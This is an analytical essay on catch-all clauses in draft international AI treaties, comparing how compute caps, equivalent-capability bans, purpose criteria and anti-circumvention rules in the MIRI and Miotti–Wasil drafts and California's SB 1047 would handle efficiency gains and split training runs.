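# Catch-all clauses in draft AI treaties: equivalent-capability bans, purpose criteria and anti-circumvention rules

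## Why a limit on computation invites a catch-all clause

Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted international treaties that would restrict the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the drafts include a compute cap, which forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. A catch-all clause is meant to cover conduct that the cap misses. It may forbid building a model as capable as a forbidden one, pursuing a forbidden aim, or arranging activities to avoid the cap. Older areas of law have similar clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals that appear on none of its lists, and tax authorities can deny the benefit of some schemes that comply with the wording of the statute.

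### Counting computation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The arithmetic this takes is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations over the whole process, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

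In Heim and Koessler's worked example, an Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

Nobody objects to arithmetic as such. Computation serves as a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts and an outsider can check it while the chips are running. Ability is harder to foresee. A model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as computation grows, but the tasks it can perform do not follow so neatly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recalls that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple sums, and that performance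 jumped at around 2 x 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers put such jumps down to all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, a developer who knows exactly how much computation a run will use does not know what the finished model will be able to do. (How well anyone can measure this afterwards is a separate dispute.)

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that an agreement restraining AI has to stop dangerous models from being trained, because once one exists, states may find it infeasible to verify that every copy is gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has published its own draft treaty. He notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Few companies make the specialised chips that training needs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes computation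 as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase common in this literature.

Proposals that agree on measuring computation still disagree on where to set the limit. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed begin regulation at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. MIRI's draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. Heim and Koessler recommend using such thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and advise against letting computation alone decide what a developer must do. A treaty that bans training above a threshold therefore relies on computation more than they recommend.

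### How a fixed cap weakens

Training methods improve, so the computation needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes K FLOP today will take K/r^t FLOP after t years, and a cap of C FLOP will by then permit abilities that take up to C x r^t FLOP today. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and r = 3, that is 2.7 x 10^25 FLOP after three years. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same process either as less computation for a fixed ability or as more ability for a fixed amount of computation. The second description should worry a drafter, because ability can keep rising under a fixed cap on computation.

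The value r = 3 is only illustrative. It matches a 2024 estimate that later policy papers used, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In that paper, it means that a run needing 10,000 top-end chips in 2022 needs only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. The latest overall estimate, by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is higher, at about 10 once training after the main run is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table applies these values to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

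| Yearly factor r | Permitted after 1 year: what once took | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the cap permits what once took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's interval) | 2 x 10^24 | 4 x 10^24 | 8 x 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3 (illustrative) | 3 x 10^24 | 9 x 10^24 | 2.7 x 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 1 year |
| 50 (high end of Ho's interval) | 5 x 10^25 | 2.5 x 10^27 | 1.3 x 10^29 | 7 months |

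Ho calls the evidence shoddy, and the larger entries deserve little weight as forecasts. Researchers infer r from a small number of public models, and they often have to guess how much computation was used to train them. The estimates also depend heavily on how they are averaged. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× by weighting some levels of ability more than others, while the median across levels is 16×.

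A deeper difficulty is that r may not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that a few inventions account for most of the measured gain and that their benefit grows with the size of the run. In one comparison, a modern design beat an older one by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at 3 x 10^16. If this holds at treaty scale, a cap would be more effective, because holding everyone to 10^24 FLOP would also limit the progress that comes from running the same inventions at larger scale. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about larger runs are extrapolation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also used small runs, of up to 10^19 FLOP. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs cut it by 3.7.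 Multiplied together, these come to a factor of about 1.9 a year, close to the bottom of Ho's interval.

A fixed cap still loosens over time. Even at r = 2, after three years it allows training that would once have taken eight times as much computation. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at their limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time a treaty takes effect. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This would lower r but leave it above 1, so the cap would keep loosening, though more slowly.

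The obvious fix is to keep lowering the cap, and most proposals provide for periodic review. To hold the permitted ability steady, the parties would have to divide the cap by r every year. At r = 10, a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to start at 10^22 after two years, where MIRI's draft now only begins monitoring. The parties would first have to agree on r, and a government that wanted a loose cap could cite a credible estimate of 2. Heim and Koessler add that there can also be good reasons to raise a threshold, for instance when the models it covers prove harmless. Between revisions, anything that becomes possible under the cap stays lawful unless another clause forbids it.

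### What the count leaves out

Four further gaps would remain even if everyone knew r. A model can gain ability from a larger one that helped to train it, but the usual count includes only the smaller model's own training. Developers also use computation after the main training run, both for further training and for letting the finished model reason for longer, and a limit on the main run covers neither. A new training method could cut the computation needed so sharply that the cap no longer bore any relation to danger. Counting conventions also differ. The European Union's AI Act counts pretraining, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning together, while most published estimates count only the final pretraining run.

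Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws then in preparation rested largely on the assumption that ability comes from scaling up this stage, just as the leading companies were turning to other methods. Heim and Koessler had estimated that enhancements made after pretraining improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, usually for about 1% of the cost of pretraining.

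Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, might be a better proxy than FLOP. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by this loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. A limit on loss would not erode with r in the same way, because a more efficient pretraining method directly lowers the loss. But Kaplan (2026), replying for OpenAI's rival Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also reports Anthropic's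 worry that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because different data sets and different ways of cutting text into units yield different scores, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

OpenAI's figures also give a reason to distrust any r estimated from older models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This comparison does not measure r, because loss falls with extra computation as well as with better methods. But writing a yearly rate into a treaty would mean assuming that the older pace still held.

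### Rules, standards and three triggers

A compute cap is over-inclusive when it forbids a harmless model that took a lot of computation, and under-inclusive when it permits a dangerous one that took little. Lowering the cap forbids more harmless models, and raising it permits more dangerous ones. A catch-all clause addresses only under-inclusion. A harmless model above the cap stays forbidden unless a separate provision exempts it.

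Lawyers would call the cap a rule and most catch-all clauses standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, leaves a judge or an official to decide that case by case. The speed limit is easy to check, and drivers know beforehand whether they are complying. The duty of care also covers a driver who does 45 on black ice, but it leaves room for argument afterwards about what due care required. "No more than 10^24 FLOP" is a rule, and "as capable as a prohibited model" is a standard. If the parties define "as capable" by a fixed score on a named test, the clause becomes more like a rule, and developers can again stay just below the threshold.

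Catch-all clauses differ most usefully in their trigger, which may be a result, a purpose or an evasion.

An equivalent-capability clause covers a model because of what it can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the original reason for a compute cap was to act before that point.

A purpose criterion makes an item or activity lawful or unlawful depending on its intended purpose. The best-known example is the general purpose criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers every toxic chemical unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. Such a criterion can apply before any computation begins, because the intention already exists. However, inspectors have to infer that intention from plans, budgets and conduct.

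An anti-circumvention clause forbids arrangements that comply with the wording of a limit but defeat its purpose. The tax-law version is the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which denies tax benefits obtained through abusive arrangements. To apply such a clause, officials must know the limit's purpose and be able to tell circumvention from an ordinary choice. Efficiency gains are hard to classify. Heim and Koessler treat them as a gradual advance in technique rather than circumvention, although the gains may affect a cap just as much.

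### Two invented cases

Suppose that a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and that no single training run has exceeded the cap.

In Case A, a developer trains a model with 6 x 10^23 FLOP. The model turns out to match an older one trained with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, so it needed about a seventeenth of the computation. Ordinary progress, without any trickery, reduces the computation needed by that much in about two and a half years at r = 3, and in about fifteen months at r = 10. The developer may or may not have expected the result.

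In Case B, a developer trains two models separately, with 8 x 10^23 FLOP each, and runs them as one system. Together they took 1.6 x 10^24 FLOP, which is 60% over the cap, but each model is under it and the cap applies to each model separately. The FLOP count is the same whether the developer combined the models for good engineering reasons or split one project in two because of the cap.

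## What the published drafts say

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who work on AI policy, wrote a *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. MIRI's draft followed in 2025 and exists in several versions. One of them, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues revised it for Appendix A of their November 2025 report. The shorter version they presented at a 2026 conference keeps the thresholds and the argument but leaves out the articles, so it changes none of the clauses.

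All these texts set the compute cap at 10^24 FLOP and add catch-all clauses to it. MIRI's drafters call their text an illustration and their figures guesses, and they say they are not well versed in international law, so some differences in wording may be accidental. In both MIRI versions, a technical body under a Director-General makes day-to-day decisions, and an Executive Council of governments oversees it.

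| Draft and clause | Type | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, Article II: ban on human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems | Equivalent-capability clause | What the system can do, or the danger it poses | Each government | Governments must prohibit it and report suspects to the UN Security Council |
| Miotti and Wasil, Article III: threshold review | Revision power | At least one meeting a year | The parties, later an agency | A new threshold |
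| MIRI, Article I: no superintelligence "by any means" | Equivalent-capability clause, with a purpose criterion for attempts | Ability to destroy humanity, or an attempt to build a system that has it | Executive Council | From extra monitoring up to military action |
| MIRI, Article I: no activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence | Equivalent-capability clause, applied to activities | Contribution to progress | Technical body and Executive Council | As above |
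| MIRI, Article II: assumed aim | Deeming clause | Unauthorised development that breaks the Article IV limits | Follows from the breach | The treaty treats the developer as aiming at superintelligence |
| MIRI, Article IV: pause order | Equivalent-capability clause | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour during training | Technical body | The run, or a whole class of runs, stops |
| MIRI, Article V: no splitting of chip clusters | Anti-circumvention clause | Dividing, hiding or reassigning chips to escape monitoring | Executive Council | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions |
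| MIRI, Article VIII: restricted research | Mixed | Expected effect of the research, or its subject | Technical body | Monitoring or a ban |
| MIRI, Article III: emergency change of limits | Revision power | A security risk if nobody acts | Director-General, then Executive Council | A new limit for 30 days, or longer with approval |

### Miotti and Wasil's ban by ability

Article II of the 2023 treaty begins by requiring governments to stop anyone from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. Between that figure and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The article explicitly uses computation as a proxy for what a model can do.

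Its fourth paragraph also commits governments to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, without using a numerical proxy. The treaty defines human-level AI as AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as AI that outperforms them in most or all domains. It sets no test or score for either. A government could make a reasonable case that the first definition covers models already on sale, or could argue that it covers nothing by pointing to the tasks at which those models still fail.

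"Highly dangerous" is even looser. The definitions explain only "dangerous" systems, which include any that pose "severe global or national security risks", and not what "highly" adds. The word "national" also widens the clause considerably. A system for breaking into one country's computer networks might qualify, though the country that built it could call it defensive. Nobody has the job of settling such a dispute. The parties promise to negotiate an international agency later, and until then they resolve disputes by whatever peaceful means they choose. Reports of suspected projects go to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

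The cap covers possession and transfer, but the equivalent-capability ban covers only development and use. A government that acquired a dangerous model trained below the cap, then stored or sold it, could argue that it had not violated the treaty. This looks like an oversight that a few added words would fix.

The treaty also defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that makes AI cheaper to develop or more capable, but doesn't use the term elsewhere. No provision restricts the research that weakens the cap. Instead, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, though the treaty sets no voting rule. Scholefield and colleagues mention this yearly review alongside Heim and Koessler's view that thresholds may need revision every couple of months. At r = 10, the cap would loosen tenfold between yearly meetings.

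### Superintelligence "by any means"

Article I of MIRI's draft forbids each party from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", or seeking to do so. The ban therefore applies regardless of the computation or method used, and it covers failed attempts.

Article II of the website draft defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, and whether a model qualified would also depend on the world around it, because better defences against pandemics or cyberattacks might take the same model out of the definition. The introduction to the November report instead describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system brilliant at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else might meet the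 Article II definition but not the introduction's.

Parties would rarely have to apply this definition directly, because the treaty's other articles cover earlier steps. Article I itself forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. MIRI's commentary explains this wording by contrasting it with a 1995 protocol that bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people. A ban worded that way does not stop anyone from making the forbidden thing by accident. MIRI's drafters think a developer could cross the point of no return without meaning to, so they consider a ban based on purpose alone insufficient.

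The effect of the words "materially advance" depends on the phrase that follows them, "as described in this Treaty". On a wide reading, a laboratory that lawfully works around every specific limit still breaches Article I if its work leads toward superintelligence. On a narrow reading, only the activities that later articles restrict count as advancing, so the words close no loopholes. The narrow reading fits the text better. Article II also defines "dangerous AI activities" by their tendency to increase the risk of superintelligence, but it leaves Articles IV to IX to make that definition concrete and allows the technical body's work to elaborate it. The draft therefore sets a broad aim and provides a power to lengthen the list of forbidden activities. Until someone uses that power, a developer can fairly argue that anything off the list is allowed.

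### The deeming clause and the pause order

Under MIRI's deeming clause, AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it.

The assumption matters because of Article XII, which permits "Protective Actions" against parties and non-parties alike. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A state may take them when there is credible evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence in breach of the agreement, provided that they are necessary and proportionate. Without the deeming clause, the accusing state would need evidence about what the developer was trying to achieve. With it, evidence of an oversized, unauthorised training run seems to be enough. (Whether a deeming clause can fairly replace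 proof of intent is a question for the comparison with chemical weapons.)

The clause provides no way to rebut the assumption. A company that overshot 10^24 FLOP while training a weather model is treated the same as one hiding a superintelligence project, unless it asked for an exemption beforehand. It is also unclear which "limits" count. Article IV sets the caps, but it also requires developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance. If an unreported run violates a limit, a university team that forgot to report a run of 2 x 10^22 FLOP, about two weeks on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, would be assumed to be aiming at superintelligence. The drafters probably meant only the caps, but the treaty should define "limits" because violating one could lead to military action.

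Either way, the deeming clause does not cover a dangerous model trained within the rules. The pause order comes closer to covering one. If monitoring of a permitted run shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can halt that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judges them safe to continue. It can also demand checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors can therefore test an unfinished model, which partly answers the objection that nobody can test a model before it exists.

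The pause order also has limits. The draft doesn't define "worrisome", and Article IV gives the technical body no power to withdraw a model once training has lawfully finished. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no oversight or approval, so in practice nobody would be watching them for worrisome signs.

### Splitting chips and splitting runs

The MIRI draft guards against evasion partly through its definitions. Computers can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and less precise arithmetic uses fewer computing resources. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, which leaves it unclear how to count a run in another format. MIRI counts either the total number of operations in the format used or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore can't run more operations under the limit.

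MIRI's draft also covers models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. The draft treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and caps each such run at 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody can legally start a very large new run from an old model.

Article V contains the draft's clearest anti-circumvention clause. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". Smaller stocks may stay outside such facilities if nobody links them into a larger cluster or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. Chips networked to work on the same job count as one cluster wherever they are. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s running efficiently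 would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Neither version has a matching clause for training runs, which is surprising given the drafters' care over chips. The cap applies to "any training run", and the definition of a run does not explain when two runs count as one. Someone could improve an old model in ten post-training runs of 9 x 10^22 FLOP each. The total would be 9 x 10^23 FLOP, nine times the limit for a single run. Each run would exceed the reporting threshold, so the technical body would know about it, but the draft has no rule for adding the runs together.

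### Restricting the research that erodes the cap

MIRI's Article VIII is meant to slow improvement in training methods. Scher and colleagues justify this partly by the danger of sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Two more inventions of that size would cut the computation needed for an ability from 10^25 FLOP to about 1.9 x 10^23, which is well under the cap, and this could perhaps happen with little warning.

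The website draft restricts any improvement to the methods for creating leading models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts training methods designed for scattered or consumer hardware, better AI chips, and all research into kinds of AI "beyond machine learning". The technical body classifies each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored) or banned. A ban on research also covers funding, teaching and publishing it. The list is long because the drafters anticipated evasion across borders, such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

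The definition of AI goes beyond machine learning for a similar reason. If the treaty covered only today's technique, researchers would have an incentive to find a different one and race ahead with it. The drafters concede that the definition may therefore be too broad and needs refinement to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

The November report is narrower. Its Article VIII covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Improvements are covered only if they "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is allowed if it does not advance general abilities. A new item covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds.

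Fewer researchers would have reason to fear the November wording, but they would find it harder to apply. If a method cuts the computation needed for training by 20%, the website draft plainly covers it, but the November text probably does not, since 20% is hardly dramatic. Ten such methods in succession would cut the computation by a factor of about nine.

The report is also inconsistent about AI other than machine learning. In its main text and the conference version, the restrictions begin with machine learning and might expand later. In Appendix A, they already cover other kinds of AI, provided the research meets the general test.

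### What changed between the MIRI versions

| Matter | Website draft | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report it first; silence for 30 days counts as approval, though the agency can take longer | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
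| Methods allowed in such runs | Any that the research rules do not ban | Only those on a whitelist |
| Research into AI beyond machine learning | All of it restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority vote of the council | Agreement of every council member |
| Amending the articles | Any party can block | The council members agree among themselves |

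The whitelist probably adds more protection than any of the changes in wording, because allowing only listed methods also rules out methods that nobody thought to ban. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, it therefore covers much of what a catch-all clause would cover, without anyone having to judge whether a model is dangerous or a developer is sincere.

The whitelist is hard to apply because developers constantly adjust their training procedures, and the report gives no rule for deciding when an adjustment becomes a new "technique" that needs its own entry. Data is even harder to classify, because the definitions count data curation and generation among the methods for creating leading models, but the whitelist provision refers simply to "AI methods and techniques". Patel and Han attributed more of the recent efficiency gains to better data than to better model design, so a whitelist that ignored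 data could miss the larger source of those gains.

The new council also changes how the emergency power works. In both versions, the Director-General can lower a compute threshold, reduce the permitted size of chip clusters or change which research is restricted, with immediate effect, if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A government that disliked a lower cap would need most of the voting members on its side to end it under the website draft, whereas China or the United States could end it alone under the November text. Another paragraph gives each of them a veto over the technical body's decisions in general, so they may not have to wait the 30 days.

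Adding a new catch-all clause is much easier under the November text than under the website draft, which allows an amendment only if no party objects. In the November text, an amendment takes effect for every party once the council members agree, so two governments could widen the prohibitions on all the others.

The November text also makes a smaller, unexplained change in wording. Article I uses "does not develop" where the website draft has "shall not develop", and "Agreement" replaces "Treaty" throughout. Lawyers usually read "shall" as the sign of a binding duty, and the deeming clause still uses it.

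### Drafts that rely on thresholds

Scholefield and colleagues' outline of a conditional treaty contains no catch-all clause. The treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. "Unacceptable" is as open a standard as anything in the MIRI draft, but it applies only to developers who have crossed the threshold. The treaty would cover a capable model below the threshold only if someone lowered the threshold in time.

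As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) sets two compute limits. Only a joint international laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody may develop models above 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP. The lower limit is a tenth of MIRI's cap, which leaves more room for efficiency gains before an ordinary developer can build something dangerous, but a sufficiently efficient model would still fall below both limits.

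*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, also favours training compute over the number of parameters, because outsiders can monitor it more easily. It expresses interest in measuring the amount and quality of training data too, but Heim and Koessler object that no standard method exists.

Other proposals make the threshold itself depend on judgement. A framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others sets no upper FLOP limit, and would prohibit development that poses an "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. The campaign group PauseAI combines a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a limit on parameters and a test of whether developers expect the model to exceed GPT-4. That test can apply before training, but a developer who predicts, sincerely or not, that the model will not exceed GPT-4 would pass it. PauseAI acknowledges that capabilities are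 hard to predict and that the test may be hard to enforce.

### Cases A and B under the two texts

The model in Case A took 6 x 10^23 FLOP and matches an older model that took 10^25. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the new model is under the cap but above the Danger Threshold, so its developer must show that safeguards are in place. The treaty also bans models by ability, but only if they are human-level, superintelligent or highly dangerous. It does not ban a model for matching one above the cap. The result is odd, because possessing the older model would be unlawful and possessing the new one, which can do the same things, would not. The parties could lower the threshold at their next yearly meeting.

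Under MIRI's website draft, the developer reports the run in advance and the technical body may watch it. If signs of unexpected ability appear halfway through, a pause order can stop the run. If they appear only in the finished model, the technical body can test the model and lower the threshold for later runs, but the model broke no limit and the deeming clause does not apply. The developer's main legal risk is that the methods it used to cut the computation needed to a seventeenth would be restricted research, and possibly banned, unless they were already in use when the treaty took effect.

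The November text would probably stop Case A earlier if the saving came from new methods, because inspectors could not approve a run that used a technique not on the whitelist. If the saving came from better data or from combining listed techniques, the inspectors might find no reason to object.

Case B, in which two models of 8 x 10^23 FLOP each run as one system, assumed a cap that applies to each model separately. Miotti and Wasil's cap can be read differently, because it covers AI "systems" and measures the computation needed to develop a system. If the pair is one system, it took 1.6 x 10^24 FLOP and is illegal, whatever the developer's reasons for building it that way. The developer would dispute this reading, because the treaty does not define where one system ends and another begins, but a government could cite the text to support it.

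The MIRI draft is weaker here. Its cap applies to each training run, defined as a "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". A government could argue that the pair is a single AI and that the two runs together form the process that optimised it, but the plainer reading is that two separate processes are two runs, both lawful. The rule against splitting applies to chips, and the developer may have used one declared cluster throughout. The research rules do not help much either, because the draft's definition of methods excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as running two finished models together.

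The November text adds the item on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds. It would apply if the developer had researched a way of training models in halves to stay under the cap, but an ordinary decision to train two models is hardly research into a method. The inspectors' discretion is a stronger safeguard. Either the American or the Chinese inspector may withhold approval, and the text does not limit the grounds, so one of them could refuse the second run on suspicion alone. But if two companies trained the models and combined them only afterwards, the inspectors would see nothing unusual in either run when they approved it.

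## Equivalent-capability clauses and their trial in national law

Neither treaty text forbids the model in Case A simply because it matches an older model trained with ten times the permitted computation. An equivalent-capability clause would. In its plainest form, such a clause counts a model as over the cap if it performs as well as models that are over the cap. California's legislature debated such a clause in 2024 and dropped it. The European Union's AI Act contains a related one, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

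### Five choices

The plain form leaves out most of what an official would need to apply it. The drafter has to choose a reference (the model or date to compare with), a measure of performance, a margin within which two models count as equivalent, when to compare them, and what the developer must have known. Any of these choices can reverse the outcome of Case A, where the new model took 6 x 10^23 FLOP to train and the cap is 10^24. The table varies one choice at a time.

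| Choice | Covers the new model | Lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | What 10^24 FLOP could produce in the older model's day | What 10^24 FLOP can produce now |
| Measure | Average score on general tests | Score on one dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens, at which the new model happens to be weak |
| Margin, if the older model is the reference | As good, or a few points short | Better by more than the tests' margin of error |
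| Moment | After training, when tests reveal the match | Before training, if nobody foresaw the match |
| Developer's knowledge | None needed | The developer must have expected the match, and did not |

The usual measure is a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of questions or tasks with a score. The drafter has to name them, or name whoever will pick them, and also decide how to combine the results. If a model has to match the reference on every benchmark, its developer can escape the clause by doing badly on one. If one benchmark is enough, the clause might take in a harmless program that is good at a single task. (Whether benchmarks are accurate enough to support a ban is a later question.)

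A clause's knowledge requirement has to suit the time at which the model is assessed. Before training, performance can only be forecast, so the clause must specify whose forecast counts. If it relies on what the developer actually believed, developers benefit from not finding out how capable the model is likely to be. Relying on what a competent developer would have expected removes that incentive, but officials must then work out what small trial runs could have shown. After training, officials can test the model without considering what the developer knew, but that is too late to prevent its creation.

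A single test on completion also misses later gains. A model that fell well short of the reference when it was finished could match it months later through post-training enhancements.

### A fixed or a moving reference

A fixed reference is the ability that a given amount of computation produced in a given year, as in "as good as 10^26 FLOP in 2024". A moving reference changes as the field advances, as in "as good as the frontier", meaning the most capable models at the time.

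If r is again the yearly efficiency factor, a fixed-reference clause that starts at C FLOP will apply from C/r^t FLOP after t years. With 10^26 FLOP in 2024 as the reference, the threshold in 2026 is about 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP at r = 3 and 10^24 FLOP at r = 10. The clause has the same effect as yearly cuts to the cap, but governments don't have to agree on r first, because the scores reflect better training methods.

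The choice of reference year still matters. If a treaty uses its year of signature and is signed s years after the older model in Case A appeared, it covers the new model only if r^s is less than 10. This limits the gap to about two years at r = 3 and one year at r = 10. If the gap is longer, the older model's abilities are part of the treaty's starting point.

A ban tied to a fixed reference model also becomes harder to enforce as it ages. If r stayed at 10 for four years, which is not a safe assumption, 10^20 FLOP would achieve what took 10^24 at the start. MIRI's draft lets people keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and by its estimate of their speed, those chips could perform 10^20 FLOP in under two hours. The prohibition itself would not change, but inspectors could no longer find breaches by watching large clusters. Somebody would also have to keep the reference model,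 or a full record of its scores, for as long as the clause lasted.

A moving reference avoids these problems, since it always covers the leaders and releases everyone else. That suits a law that places duties on the leading developers, but it makes little sense in a ban. A treaty that forbids models matching the frontier forbids the best lawful models, then the next best once they become the frontier, and so on. If the frontier advances despite the treaty, a model that was dangerous last year drops out of the ban even if it is still dangerous. Such a clause would cover the new model in Case A only if nobody had built anything much better since the older one.

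### California's clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons, attacks on infrastructure and harms of similar severity. The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with enough computation that it could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The bill based this comparison on benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models.

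This was a fixed-reference clause, based on the performance one could expect from a given amount of computation rather than the performance of the finished model. A developer whose modest training run produced an unexpectedly strong model would probably not have been covered. This was consistent with the rest of the bill, because the duties began before training. The developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol, and could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

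The reference was odd, because nobody was known to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, reports Wiener's estimate that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 FLOP. Unless somebody trained a model with ten times as much compute before the end of the year, developers would have had to compare their planned models with extrapolated scores for a hypothetical one.

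The Senate committee understood the clause as a response to efficiency gains. A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also argued that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that size is a poor guide to risk because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The objection about obsolescence applies better to a fixed FLOP threshold than to a clause that adjusts the threshold. The coalition's point about risk is stronger, since a test of general performance can also miss a small model built for one harmful task.

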